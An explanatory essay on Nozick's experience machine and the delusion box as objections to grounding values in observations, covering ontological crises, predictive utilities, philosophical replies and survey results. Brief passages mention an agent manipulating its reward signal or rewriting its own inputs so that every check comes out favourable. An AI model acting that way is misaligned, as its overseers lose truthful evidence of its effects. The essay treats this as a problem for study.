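# The Experience Machine and the Delusion Box as Objections to Grounding Values in Observations

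## Why values might be tied to observations, and the terms needed

The experience machine and the delusion box are imaginary devices that supply a perfect illusion. Philosophers and computer scientists use them to object to theories on which an agent's values depend only on what the agent observes, or would observe if it looked. (An agent is any person, animal or program that acts in pursuit of a goal.) In *The Experience Machine*, the philosopher Robert Nozick (1974) imagined a machine that would stimulate a person's brain to produce any experience the person might want. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau imagined the delusion box, which lets an artificial agent rewrite its own inputs. If values depend only on observations, an illusion that never fails seems to be worth as much as the real thing, and critics take that as a reason to reject these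 theories.

One reason to ground values in observations comes from a problem about what happens to an agent's values when its picture of the world changes. Stating this problem requires a few terms.

### A plant behind a window

Suppose a keeper looks after a plant in a closed room and wants it to be alive. The keeper can see into the room only through a window. A tap outside the room runs water into the pot. Each day the keeper looks at the window and then opens the tap or leaves it shut.

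An *observation* is whatever reaches an agent through its senses or sensors at one step, such as the patch of green or brown the keeper sees on one day. Opening the tap is an *action*. The keeper's *history* is the sequence of actions and observations so far, such as green, tap, green, no tap, brown. The history is all the evidence the keeper has, and it doesn't include the fact that the plant is alive.

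To infer the plant's state from the history, the keeper needs a *world model*, an account of what states the world can be in, how they change and what observations they produce. The simplest one here has two states, plant alive and plant dead. These are *hidden states*, because the keeper has to infer them. The window mostly shows green when the plant is alive, a plant without water tends to die, and a dead plant stays dead. In *Math for AI safety*, a survey for mathematicians, Levine (2026) writes a world model as a pair $(p, T)$. Here $p$ is a probability distribution over combinations of state and observation, so it determines how likely a green window is if the plant is alive. $T$ gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and the action.

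The keeper's belief assigns a probability to each hidden state, and the keeper updates it in two steps each day. First the keeper applies $T$ to yesterday's belief, which makes death somewhat more likely because the tap stayed shut. Then the keeper looks at the window and uses Bayes's rule to shift the belief towards whichever state made that observation more probable.

A model may not match the world. In Levine's example, a delivery drone's map mislabels a highway as the destination, so the drone sets a pizza down in traffic. The keeper would be in the same position if somebody had fixed a photograph of a healthy plant to the inside of the glass, because the two-state model doesn't include that possibility. A larger model could include it, but the living plant and the photograph would still look alike from outside. According to *Agents Over Cartesian World Models*, an essay that classifies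 agents by what they value, this is the normal situation for people. They can have the same observation in different states, whereas an agent that observed its whole environment would have a different observation for every state.

The remaining term is *utility function*, a rule that assigns numbers to outcomes, with higher numbers for those the agent prefers. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that such numbers exist for any agent whose preferences among gambles meet four conditions: the agent can compare any two gambles; if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C; tiny changes in the odds do not reverse its preferences; and mixing two gambles with the same third one, in the same proportion, does not change which one it prefers. Such an agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility.

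The theorem puts no restriction on what may count as an outcome, and that is where the dispute over observations starts. Levine takes an outcome to be a complete trajectory,

$$\tau = (s_1, o_1, a_1, \ldots, s_N, o_N, a_N),$$

which lists the hidden state $s$, the observation $o$ and the action $a$ at each of $N$ steps. A keeper who wants the plant to live can let $u(\tau)$ be the number of days on which $s_t$ is "alive". A different keeper, who just likes a green window, can let it be the number of days on which $o_t$ is green. The second keeper has an *observation-based utility*, one whose value depends only on the observations the agent receives. Both keepers will water the plant, and as long as nobody brings a photograph it might be hard to tell them apart. In many toy examples it is impossible, as *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* points out, because every state has an observation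 of its own and the same agent fits either description.

Observation-based utilities also arise outside philosophy. The same essay gives the example of a program that plays a video game and values the score it sees, and puts people who would enter the experience machine in the same class. Active inference, a theory from neuroscience, makes the idea quite general by representing a goal as a probability distribution $g$ over the observations the agent would like to have. Levine illustrates this with a creature whose distribution puts almost all its probability on a body temperature of 37°C. The creature finds cold surprising, so it puts on a coat. If we ignore the extra value the theory places on gaining information, this creature maximises the utility $u(\tau) = \sum_t \log g(o_t)$, which contains no hidden states.

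### When the world model changes

Although the keeper who counts living days sounds like the more normal of the two, that keeper's wish refers to an entry in a world model, and agents sometimes replace their world models.

Suppose the keeper grew up believing that every plant either has a vital force or lacks it, and that being alive means having it. The keeper then studies botany and adopts a new model, which contains cells, membranes and sugars but no vital force. It often looks obvious which states in the new model are the ones the keeper wanted. It does not look obvious for a plant whose leaves have died while a few cells still divide in the root, because the old model had no state that corresponds to this one.

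De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, described the general problem. He calls an agent's world model its ontology, and an ontological crisis occurs when the agent adopts a new ontology in which its original goal may not be well defined. His example is an agent that knows classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature, which it computes from the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts a quantum model, which may contain no reference to atoms, it is no longer clear how it should evaluate a state, and it cannot plan until it has settled this. Keeping the old model would avoid the crisis, but de Blanc thinks that an agent with a fixed ontology is not very powerful.

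De Blanc also tried a repair for small models with finitely many hidden states. A map from the new model to the old one assigns each new state a probability distribution over old states. The value of a new state is the average value of the old states, weighted by those probabilities. De Blanc chooses this map together with a second map from the old model to the new one, searching for the pair under which each model best matches the other in how states change after each action and in what the sensors receive.

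In his test case, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four positions, and it wants to be at the right end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it learns that the corridor has five positions. The best map from ten runs of the search matched each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one, so the agent still wanted to be at the right end, as most people would expect. The map split the middle position of the five almost evenly between the two old inner positions (0.503 and 0.496).

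The right end is an easy goal to translate, though, because it has its own observation in both models. If the agent had wanted to stand second from the left, the same map would have given full value to the new second position and about half value to the new middle one. It is hard to say whether that matches the old goal. De Blanc himself called the method ad hoc and said it takes too much computation for large models.

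A harder case is the diamond maximiser in *Ontology identification problem*, an article on the AI alignment wiki Arbital. The designers want a program to make as much diamond as possible, and they define diamond as carbon atoms that each bond to four other carbon atoms. The program's model treats carbon atoms as basic objects. If the program later finds evidence for protons and quantum fields, the sensible response would be to reinterpret carbon atoms as atoms whose nuclei have six protons, and keep making diamond. Arbital calls this step utility rebinding and treats it as an open problem. The step also involves value choices, because once the program's model includes neutrons, it has to decide whether carbon-14 counts.

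Preventing the program from changing its model does not help either. If the program can only model universes made of classical atoms, then the simplest explanation of its quantum experiments is that a gigantic computer made of atoms is simulating quantum physics and sending the results to its webcam. The program would then try to make diamonds in the hypothesized universe that contains this computer.

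It is less clear than these examples suggest how often such trouble must arise. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) considers two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about what they will observe but explain them with different hidden variables. The paper assumes that each agent's variable accounts for all the dependence between the separate parts of what the agents observe, so that the parts are independent once its value is known. Under that assumption, Alice can be certain that her variable is a function of Bob's, whatever variable Bob uses, if and only if each part on its own is enough to work out the value of her variable.

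The temperature of a gas at equilibrium passes this test if the parts are separate chunks of the gas. Alice can work out the temperature from any chunk, and once she knows it, she learns nothing more about one chunk from the detailed state of another. Whether a plant is alive might come close to passing, if Alice could tell from a single leaf. But the leaves also share light, soil and pests, so knowing that the plant is alive would not account for everything they have in common.

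In practice, concepts often do carry over from one model to another. Wentworth and Lorell note that babies learn a word from a handful of examples, which would be impossible unless they already had most of the candidate meanings in mind. So a change of model need not cause a crisis. But the keeper has no general assurance that it won't, and Levine still lists as an open question whether two models that make identical predictions must be translatable into each other.

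### What the old and new models share

The keeper who gave up vital forces for cells still looks at the same window, which still shows green or brown, and both models make predictions about it. De Blanc likewise assumes that the signals an agent can receive and send are fixed features of its body, and that every model it considers has to use them. He leaves aside what should happen if somebody replaces the sensors. He observes that one could therefore avoid ontological crises by defining utility entirely on what the agent perceives. Marcus Hutter's AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power, does this by maximising the values that arrive on a reward channel. De Blanc objects that the people who build an agent care about its effects on the environment, for which a reward signal is only a proxy, and that the agent may try to manipulate whatever produces the signal.

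Observations have a second attraction, which holds even if the model never changes. A program that learns its world model from experience may end up with one that its designers cannot read. Arbital makes this point about AIXI, whose hypotheses are arbitrary computer programs that predict its inputs. One of these programs might simulate the world atom by atom, and nobody would know where in it to look for the diamonds. The webcam predictions are the only part of the hypothesis whose meaning the designers know in advance, because those predictions must have the same format as the webcam's actual signal.

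An agent's values can rest on this common ground in two ways. The agent can value the observations themselves, like the keeper who counts green days. Or it can value states of the world, but give the same value to any two states that lead to the same probabilities of future observations for every course of action. A utility function of this second kind is called a *predictive utility*.

Vanessa Kosoy's essay *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* develops the second approach and contrasts it with de Blanc's. De Blanc translates a goal from one model into another, whereas Kosoy looks for goals that already have a meaning in every model. Predictions make this possible because the states of any model predict something. An agent can have such a goal without observing its own success. In one of Kosoy's examples, Alice lives in Dominica and gives money to the Against Malaria Foundation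 to save somebody in Africa. She will probably never see the result, but somebody can measure the existence and well-being of the people she wants to help.

In another of her examples, which is similar to the keeper's window, an agent uses levers to shape scrap metal into paperclips inside a box. Opening the shutter on the box's window shows the agent the metal, but also makes the machinery inside thrash about and ruin the metal's shape. An agent that wants there to be paperclips in the box opens the shutter now and then to learn which levers work, and otherwise keeps it closed. It values what the window would have shown, even though it usually doesn't look.

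The experience machine seems to threaten both approaches because a person in Nozick's tank has the same observations as somebody who is really writing a great novel. If the machine is good enough, their observations would still match no matter what the two of them tried. The delusion box also seems to threaten both, because an agent that controls its own inputs can give itself a green window today and make every later check on the plant come out green.

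## The experience machine argument, premise by premise

Nozick presented the experience machine in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) and returned to it in *The Examined Life* (1989). He used it to ask whether anything matters to people besides how their lives feel from the inside.

### What Nozick imagined

The person in the machine floats in a tank with electrodes attached to the brain. They have experiences such as writing a novel or making a friend, and believe that everything is really happening. The person programs these experiences in advance and can choose them from a library compiled from the lives of many other people. In the 1974 version, the person plugs in for life but comes out of the tank every two years, for ten minutes or ten hours, to choose the experiences for the next two.

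Nozick then removes some easy reasons for refusing. Other people can plug in too, so nobody has to stay outside to look after them, and he tells readers to ignore the question of who would service the machines. He treats a few moments of distress beforehand as minor compared with a lifetime of bliss. In the tidier 1989 version, friendly beings from another galaxy provide the machines, people forget on entering that they have done so, and an optional random device lets them program some uncertainty. Nozick specifies there that he is asking whether plugging in would be the very best life, or equal best, and not whether it would be better than a life of torture.

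Nozick expects most readers to refuse, and in 1974 he gave three reasons. First, people want to do certain things, and often they want the experience only because they want to do the thing itself. Second, they want to be a certain sort of person. Nozick thinks there is no longer any fact about what somebody who has floated in a tank for years is like, including whether they are courageous, kind or witty. He calls plugging in "a kind of suicide". Third, the machine confines people to a man-made world and cuts them off from any deeper reality.

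Nozick imagines two more machines that might mend these defects. A transformation machine turns people into whatever sort of person they would like to be, and a result machine produces in the world any result they would have produced. He finds it disturbing that such machines would live people's lives for them, and he suggests that people may want to live their own lives in contact with reality. He ends the passage by arguing that until somebody has worked out what matters to people besides experience, and has shown that it doesn't apply to animals, nobody can reasonably claim that only an animal's felt experiences limit what people may do to it.

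In 1989 Nozick said more about this contact. He described a happy man whose friends and critics only pretend to admire his work, whose partner has secret affairs and whose children detest him. Few parents would wish such a life on their children, however pleasant it felt. The man enjoys his success and his family because he believes they are real, and he wants them to be real. Besides true beliefs, contact includes exploring the world, responding to it and changing it. Nozick would object less to a machine that gave everybody matching parts of one shared illusion, but he would still object.

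Nozick also argues that contact with reality is important whether or not anybody wants it, and that people want it because it is important. He therefore denies that the machine is inadequate simply because people happen to want that contact.

### The argument and its target

The following version of the argument covers both Nozick's case and the later variants:

1. Two lives can be exactly alike in experience, although one person is in contact with the world and the other is in the machine.
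2. The life in the machine is worse than the other, or there is a reason to refuse it that does not apply to the other.
3. If value depends on experience alone, two lives that are alike in experience have the same value.
4. Therefore, value does not depend on experience alone.

Premise 3 only defines what it means to depend on experience alone, so the dispute is about premises 1 and 2. The word "value" must also keep the same meaning throughout the argument. It can mean what is good for the person living the life, which philosophers call well-being, or what somebody wants or has reason to choose.

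Philosophers usually direct the argument at hedonism, the view that only pleasure is good for a person in itself and only pain is bad. But the premises don't refer to pleasure. Hawkins (2016), in *The Experience Machine and the Experience Requirement*, uses the name *experientialism* for any theory on which only mental states are good or bad for a person in themselves, and points out that the argument works equally well against all such theories, if it works at all.

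Older objections to hedonism did not challenge experientialism. Hawkins repeats an example from James Griffin about Sigmund Freud, who in his final illness refused painkillers because they dulled his thinking. If Freud chose well, then pleasure and the absence of pain are not all that matters. But he was still choosing one state of mind over another, so an experientialist could agree with his choice. An experientialist could not accept that a life in the machine is worse than a real life that feels the same. That claim also conflicts with a view mentioned in the *Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy* entry on the machine, that people are better off when they *believe* they are getting what they want, because people in the tank always believe this.

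In Nozick's own case, life in the tank is meant to feel better than the reader's current life, rather than the same. A reader who refuses it must therefore think that contact with reality is worth more than the extra happiness. Premise 2 is a weaker claim, since it requires only that contact with reality counts for something when everything else is equal.

### Whether two lives can be exactly alike

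One way to resist the argument is to deny that a machine could match a real life. In *The Experience Machine*, Bramble (2016) considers the suggestion that the machine could not supply the pleasure of acting freely, because a person who lives through a recording makes no choices. He answers that instead of playing a recording, the machine could improve the options the person seems to have and let them choose.

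Bramble takes more seriously the possibility that some pleasures of love and friendship require real companions, because an artificial character without a mind could not manage the necessary subtlety of speech, expression and gesture. The *Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy* objects that this contradicts the thought experiment, in which Nozick stipulates that the machine provides the experience of loving somebody and being loved in return. Bramble admits that even if the machine could not provide these pleasures, they would have to be so valuable that nothing else in the machine could make up for them.

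Another proposal counts the cause of an experience as part of the experience. *In Defense of Happiness* (Silverstein, 2000) attributes this defense of hedonism to the philosopher Wendy Donner. On her definition, a hallucinated friendship is a different experience from a real one even if nobody could feel the difference. Silverstein replies that a hedonist could accept this definition and restate hedonism in terms of how things feel to the subject. A life with the hallucinated friendship would then match a life with the real one in the respect relevant to hedonism.

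Fred Feldman's truth-adjusted hedonism gives a pleasure more weight when the person takes it in something true. This makes the real life better than the one in the machine, even if the feelings are the same. But it also makes the value of a pleasure depend on facts outside the person's experience, so anyone who holds this view accepts the argument's conclusion. Lin (2015) notes in *How to Use the Experience Machine* that other philosophers have doubted whether such a view is hedonism.

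Nozick's remark about suicide suggests another reply to the argument. If the machine had to erase the memory of plugging in, and this ended the person's existence, the machine would give that person no pleasures. Bramble answers by imagining that somebody else plugs a person in while they are asleep. The sleeper never made a choice, so there is no memory of it to erase, and being plugged in still doesn't seem best for the sleeper.

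None of these objections does much damage to premise 1 if "alike in experience" means alike in how things feel from the inside.

### What is good for a person and what the person wants

Premise 2 is much harder to establish. Silverstein accepts that the machine shows people care about more than their experiences, but he denies that anything follows about their well-being. In his view, Nozick's argument moves from "we care about other things" to "other things matter" and then to "there is more to a good life than happiness", and "matter" changes its meaning along the way. Whether it rains today can matter to someone just because they hope for rain, but that doesn't make rain part of their well-being.

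The gap would close if people's desires reliably showed what is good for them, and Silverstein tries several versions of this idea. Well-being can't simply consist in getting what one wants, because people often get what they wanted and are no better off. Nor is it enough that almost everyone shares a desire, since almost everyone wants to be rich, yet some people live good lives without money. That leaves desires for things that almost everyone wants for their own sake.

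Silverstein challenges this last proposal by imagining a world in which tobacco companies have put a powerfully addictive chemical in their cigarettes. Nearly everyone there wants to smoke for its own sake, but doesn't enjoy it. They refuse a cure when offered one. It is hard to believe that smoking is the only thing good for these people, so even a nearly universal desire of this kind can be a poor guide to well-being.

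People could also refuse the machine for reasons unrelated to their own good. Nozick tries to rule out one such reason, the wish to help others, by letting everyone plug in. Hawkins thinks curiosity is harder to rule out. She would not enter the machine herself because she would never learn what happened to the people she loves, and knowing in advance that they would be fine would not comfort her much. She suspects she would want to know even if knowing were not good for her. Silverstein adds that a life in the tank may strike people as ugly, or as a waste of human abilities, and that such judgments are hard to separate from judgments about well-being.

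Hawkins concludes that Nozick's way of posing the question leads to a dilemma. If we can't tell which of people's reasons for refusing concern their own well-being, their refusal proves nothing about experientialism. If we decide in advance which reasons do, we are already relying on a theory of well-being that an experientialist need not accept.

Bramble thinks this criticism rests on a misunderstanding of why Nozick asks about the choice. On his reading, Nozick asks readers to imagine choosing because it helps them see directly that plugging in would not be best for a person, and he infers nothing from what people would choose. Bramble's version of the argument therefore has only two premises: plugging in would not be best for a person, and hedonism entails that it would be. Fears about a power failure or the scientists turning evil are then irrelevant, because one can ask whether the machine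 would be best for somebody to whom none of this happens.

Not everyone finds this argument in Nozick. Feldman, whom Bramble quotes, points out that Nozick never mentions welfare in the 1974 passage and writes almost entirely about what matters to people or what they would choose, so he may only be making a claim about psychology. Bramble's reading fits the 1989 text better, since Nozick calls his question one of value there. The psychological claim is easier to defend, and even Silverstein accepts it.

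### Comparing two finished lives

Some philosophers leave out the choice and compare two lives that have already ended. Hawkins, borrowing the idea from Roger Crisp, imagines twins named Molly and Polly. Molly has a wonderful life in the real world and dies at a hundred. Scientists put Polly into an experience machine soon after birth, where her life feels exactly like Molly's at every moment, and she also dies content at a hundred. An experientialist has to hold that the two lives were equally good for the twins, so anyone who thinks Molly's was better should reject experientialism.

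Lin argues that the best way to use the machine against hedonism is to compare two lives. Weijers and Nicholls (2018) summarise his version, in which A and B have lives that feel the same, B's life takes place in a machine, and nobody cares about B or depends on him. If A has more well-being than B, hedonism is false. Nobody in this story decides whether to plug in, so there is less chance that the reader's judgement will be affected by curiosity, a sense of duty or status quo bias, the tendency to prefer what one already has. Lin thinks the case gives us some reason to reject hedonism but doesn't settle the matter.

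Shelly Kagan's example of the deceived businessman makes the argument without a machine. In the summary by Weijers (2017), two successful businessmen die believing that they had loving wives, adoring children, a thriving business and the respect of their community. One was right, but the other man's wife was unfaithful, his children and neighbours were using him, and his partner had stolen so much that the business was about to go bankrupt. Their lives felt the same, yet most people would rather have the life of the man who was right.

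This case is easier to imagine than Polly's, but it tests something narrower. The deceived man did run a business and raise children, though he lacked the love and respect he thought he had, whereas Polly never met anybody. Readers' disapproval of the people who deceived him might also affect how they judge his life. Weijers argues in *Has the deceived businessman been deceiving philosophers?* (2017) that structural problems make the case unreliable as evidence about well-being.

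Comparing matched lives raises what *Nozick's experience machine thought experiment has many problems* (2018) calls the freebie problem, which arises when two cases differ only in that one offers an extra good without any sacrifice. A reader gives up nothing by picking the life with contact with reality, so the preference may be very weak, or may just be a way of breaking a tie. In Nozick's own case, people have to give up happiness to stay in the real world, so their refusal to enter the machine is better evidence of how much they care about contact with reality.

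Bramble has a different doubt. He finds the claim that two lives are equally good if they feel the same from birth to death much more intuitive than the claim that plugging in halfway through a life would be best. One can accept the first claim, deny the second, and still reject experientialism. Contact with reality might matter only to somebody who already has attachments in the real world, as a person in mid-life does and Polly does not. One could test this with two people who have the same past. One carries on as before, and the other enters a machine that supplies exactly the experiences the first will have. If the second person loses something, value doesn't depend on experience alone.

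If Polly's life was worse, it might be because the facts were not as she wanted them to be, or because she didn't know the facts. Hawkins separates these explanations by imagining four lives that differ only in whether Polly gets something she wants and whether she knows the truth about it.

| What happens to Polly's desire | Does she know? | If only the facts count | If only knowledge counts |
|---|---|---|---|
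| It is frustrated | Yes | Worse | Better |
| It is satisfied | Yes | Better | Better |
| It is frustrated | No | Worse | Worse |
| It is satisfied | No | Better | Worse |

The case of the twins does not show which of the two explanations is right, because Polly lacks both things. A theory may also give weight to both, or allow that facts outside the mind are good for a person only if that person knows about them. Hawkins adds that to reject experientialism, one only has to think that life in the machine falls short of the best, not that it is bad. For a homeless orphan with no prospect of anything better, the machine might be a good choice.

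### Hedonist explanations of the intuition

Some hedonists accept that plugging in seems a bad idea and try to explain why it would seem so even if hedonism were true. Silverstein starts from a theory of desire he takes from Richard Brandt and Peter Railton, which says that a desire grows stronger when acting on it makes people happy and weaker when acting on it makes them unhappy. Someone who takes up philosophy because it is enjoyable may in time want to do it for its own sake. Silverstein combines this theory with Henry Sidgwick's observation that people who aim only at their own happiness tend not to find it. Over the years, people therefore come to want other things more than happiness.

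Silverstein argues that people come to want contact with reality because being deceived nearly always ends in suffering. In the experience machine, deception never hurts, so he concludes that people's reluctance to plug in is a sensible habit applied outside the conditions in which they formed it. He also suggests that hedonism best explains why desires like this one all lead back to happiness.

Bramble reports an evolutionary explanation from Crisp. Early humans who valued honesty were harder to deceive, and those who valued accomplishment for itself became better hunters and earned food and status. Both groups would have left more descendants, whether or not honesty and accomplishment are good for people in themselves. Sharon Hewitt makes a more general argument, according to the *Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy*. Thought experiments draw out judgments that people make before reflection,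 and people can't see where these judgments come from, even on later reflection. So the judgments are not direct evidence of what is valuable in itself.

The *Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy* objects that Silverstein's argument depends on psychological hedonism, the view that people are only ever motivated by pleasure, and that people's refusal to enter the machine is evidence against this view. But Silverstein explicitly allows that people want things other than pleasure for their own sake. His argument requires only that happiness played a large part in producing those desires.

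Bramble's challenges are more damaging. Silverstein and Crisp would have to explain how wanting something for oneself leads to the judgment that it is good for people in general. They would also have to say which judgments about well-being can still be trusted, since the belief that happiness is good presumably has a history too. Finally, Bramble finds it obvious that plugging in would not be best, although he doubts that he has any desire for contact with reality for its own sake.

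Silverstein also infers hedonism from the origin of our desires, and Lin rejects this inference. Even if evolution shaped our values because they helped us reproduce, we would not conclude that reproduction is the only thing good for us. Similarly, happiness could be the source of all our desires without being the only thing worth having.

These replies leave hedonists with a weaker but reasonable position. If the history of our intuition about the machine would have produced it even if hedonism were true, the intuition deserves less weight. Silverstein ends by asking, as D. W. Haslett does, why something that could not affect a person's experience should make that person worse off. The man who wants his children's love to be real can answer that he is worse off because he doesn't have what he wants. But this answer depends on the connection between desire and well-being that Silverstein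 disputes.

If well-being consists in getting what one wants, then the value of contact with reality depends on what the person wants. Bramble points out that some people say they would be happy to plug in, and this theory implies that the machine could be best for them. Most of us tend to think they are making a mistake, so he suggests treating the machine as an objection to both hedonism and desire-based theories.

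### Observations in place of experiences

We can state the argument without mentioning experiences. Let an *observation stream* be the whole sequence of observations that an agent receives. Premise 1 then becomes the claim that two agents can receive the same stream while the world around them differs. The photograph behind the keeper's window is an example. This version is easier to defend than the original because we don't have to decide whether a simulated friendship feels like a real one.

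How much the new premise covers depends on how the illusion works. A fixed program in the tank might match a real life only for the one course of action the person takes. A machine that offers options and responds to choices, like the one Bramble describes, could match it for every course of action. An observation-based utility gives the two lives the same value in both cases, but a predictive utility has to do so only if the match holds for every course of action.

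Premise 3 holds by definition for any observation-based utility. Premise 2 holds only in part. An agent without experiences may have no well-being, and we can't tell from intuitions about Polly whether anything can be good or bad for such an agent. But the agent can still prefer one outcome to another. The keeper who counts the days on which the plant is alive prefers the living plant to the photograph, while the keeper who counts green days is indifferent. Premise 2 is therefore true of the first keeper and false of the second, so the argument establishes only that an agent with the first keeper's preferences doesn't have an observation-based utility.

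When the agents are people, this removes Silverstein's main objection. He argued that wanting contact with reality doesn't show that it is good for us, but he granted that we do want it. A utility function represents what an agent prefers, so if people prefer a real life to an illusion with the same observations, an observation-based utility function misrepresents their preferences. Nozick's claim that contact is important whether or not anybody wants it does not apply to utility functions, which can leave contact out without inconsistency. If the second keeper is making a mistake, it must be by a standard other than the keeper's own preferences, such as the wishes of the plant's owner.

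## What people choose in experience machine surveys

Nozick did not ask other people whether they would enter the machine. *'Experience machines'* (Mousa, 2024) quotes the philosopher Frank Hindriks as saying that Nozick was sharing his own intuition. Later writers made people's choices part of the argument. In the version Weijers and Nicholls consider, most reasonable people prefer reality even when told to ignore their responsibilities to others, and the best explanation is that reality matters to them in itself. Surveys can test whether most people refuse the machine and whether they refuse for that reason.

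### How many people refuse

Weijers gave Nozick's 1974 version of the scenario to 79 first-year university students, and 66 of them (84%) preferred reality (*Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, 2013). The students came from two philosophy classes and two marketing classes, which didn't differ significantly in their answers. Hindriks and Douven used a shorter version, and about 70% of their participants refused the machine, according to Mousa.

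A later survey had a much closer result. In *Experience Machine Experiments* (2018), Weijers surveyed 140 Americans through Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. They read that they had already tried a machine and had found life in it vastly more enjoyable. Weijers told them to assume the machines always work, to ignore the effects on family and society, and to say what would be best for themselves. Only 58% refused the machine. The sample and the wording both changed, so it is unclear which lowered the figure.

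People can refuse for several reasons at once, and a simple formula helps to keep these apart. Suppose somebody values a possible life at

$$V = h + c\,r + k\,s.$$

Here $h$ is how enjoyable the life is, $r$ is 1 for a life in reality and 0 for a life in the machine, and $s$ is 1 if the life continues the one the person already knows and 0 if it doesn't. The weights $c$ and $k$ measure how much the person cares about reality and about continuity. This person refuses Nozick's offer if $c + k$ is greater than the extra enjoyment in the machine, so the refusal alone doesn't show that $c$ is above zero. Somebody who only wants life to keep looking the way it always has would also refuse, and an observation-based utility could represent that wish.

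### Preferring the life one already has

In 1994 Adam Kolber suggested reversing the choice by asking people whether they would leave a machine they were already in. Felipe De Brigard tried this in 2010 with 72 American undergraduates, asking them to imagine learning that their life so far had been a simulation (*If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?*). The blog post *a response to experience machine* (2022) quotes part of the scenario, in which the staff apologise for connecting the wrong person. The student can go back to real life or stay connected and forget the conversation.

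De Brigard told one group of 24 that their real life was in a maximum security prison, and another that they were really a multimillionaire artist in Monaco. He told a third group nothing about their life outside the machine. *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (Rowland, 2017) reports that 87% of the prison group and 50% of the Monaco group chose to stay in the machine.

The *Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy* says that the share choosing reality fell to 13% when people imagined being in the machine already. But that figure comes from the prison group, where 3 of 24 students chose to leave, and reluctance to go to prison is weak evidence of status quo bias. The Monaco group is more informative, because half of those students stayed even though leaving offered both contact with reality and a very pleasant life. For those who stayed, $k$ seems to have outweighed everything else.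 But the group had only 24 students, so the share in a larger population could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 70%.

De Brigard blames status quo bias. Rowland objects that the reversed case doesn't remove this bias, because it makes the machine the status quo and so biases the answers the other way. *There's No Place Like Home* (Weijers 2019) summarises a different objection, which Basil Smith raised in 2011. Smith argues that somebody who leaves the machine loses every familiar person and place, and that it is rational to want to keep things of value.

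De Brigard also tried a version that stressed how different life outside would be, and 59% of the students who read it chose to stay in the machine. Smith's similar version put even more emphasis on having to start again. He gave it to a broader group of people in two countries, and 71% chose to stay. These results fit either explanation, since a bias towards the familiar and a reasonable attachment to it would both lead people to stay.

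To see how much relationships matter, Weijers added to his 2018 scenario that the reader's family, friends and dependants have all entered their own machines and will never have contact with the reader again. The reader's machine would supply enhanced copies of them. Of the 101 Americans who read this version, 68% accepted the machine, compared with 42% of those who read the version without this detail.

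In his 2019 slides, Weijers concludes that Nozick was wrong about the supreme importance of reality and that people matter more. But the original version also offered enhanced copies of the reader's favourite people. The difference of 26 percentage points suggests that about a quarter of readers refuse the copies while they can still have the real people, but accept them once the real people are gone. This looks like a preference about the world, although a narrower one than Nozick described, because these readers want their actual friends and care less about reality without them.

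Weijers made the best attempt to remove the influence of the status quo, using a story about a stranger named Boris. Boris learns that he has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, without noticing the switches. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. He must now live entirely in one or the other, and he will forget having chosen. Students had to say which would be best for Boris himself, ignoring everyone else. A narrow majority of 54.5% chose the machine, apparently 42 of 77 students, though Rowland gives the sample as 82.

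Acceptance of the machine rose by about 40 percentage points compared with Nozick's version. The 2018 slides divide this rise into three steps. Removing irrelevant features of Nozick's story, while still asking readers about their own lives, added 16 points. Asking about a stranger instead added 12, and splitting the stranger's past between the machine and reality added another 12. When Weijers first compared the last two versions in 2011, 45 of 93 students accepted the machine without the split, and 75 of 124 accepted it with the split. The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

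About 45% of the students still chose reality for Boris. He has no single familiar life to protect, so $k$ should make little difference. These students apparently thought contact with reality was worth a large loss of enjoyment.

### Doubts about the machine and duties to others

Many people who refuse to plug in don't accept the story as told. They worry, for example, that the machine will break down or that it won't be as pleasant as promised. Philosophers call this *imaginative resistance*. According to the *Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, it affected 34%, or about 22, of the 66 students who refused in Weijers's test of Nozick's version.

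Without those 22 students, 44 of the remaining 57 (77%) still refused. Even if all 22 would have plugged in had they believed the story, 56% of the whole group would still have refused. Disbelief therefore can't explain most of the result. This calculation takes people's stated reasons at face value, but Weijers warns that the real causes of their choices may have been unconscious.

Other reasons are harder to classify. About 9% of those who refused said, roughly, that coming out every two years would be depressing, which a hedonist could also say. Weijers attributed another 10% of refusals to overactive imagination, including those of people who found the machine scary or unnatural. The *Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy* calls this partly unfair, because Nozick himself objected that the machine's world is artificial.

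Rewriting the scenario is a better way to deal with such doubts. In his versions, Weijers told students that they had been in a machine before, that it had felt as if they were making their own decisions, and that they had never suspected they were in one. About two thirds of them still refused when choosing for themselves.

Hindriks and Douven tried to make the offer less outlandish by replacing the machine with a pill. Mousa reports that 53% would take an "experience pill", which works like the machine but lets people remain in the world. More people, 89%, would take a pill that improves their abilities without changing how they perceive reality.

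More people may accept the experience pill than the machine because the technology is familiar, or because they don't have to leave the world, which was much of what they disliked about the machine. The comparison can't separate these explanations because the two offers differ in both ways. The *Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy* argues that the pill poses a different choice, between pleasure and having feelings that suit one's situation.

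Duties to others are another common reason for refusing. Some of Weijers's students said they had responsibilities, even though Nozick lets everyone plug in. The later surveys include an instruction to ignore such duties, but people may not be able to follow it. Weijers's story works better because everyone close to the reader is already in a machine and doesn't need looking after. About 32% still refused. Weijers asks how many of these people wanted reality as such, and how many wanted real relationships or a real place.

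### When both lives are equally happy

Rowland argues that even the story about Boris doesn't test whether people care about reality. Someone might think contact with reality is good for Boris but the extra pleasure in the machine matters more. Rowland calls this view pleasure-weighted non-hedonism. In the formula, $c$ is above zero but smaller than the difference in enjoyment. This would also explain why De Brigard's students were more willing to leave the machine for Monaco than for prison.

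In Rowland's version, half of Boris's best experiences have happened in reality and half in the machine, and his future will be equally long and happy whichever life he chooses. Rowland also told participants that the machine would not malfunction. Of 81 people surveyed on Mechanical Turk, 73 (90%) said that Boris should choose the real life.

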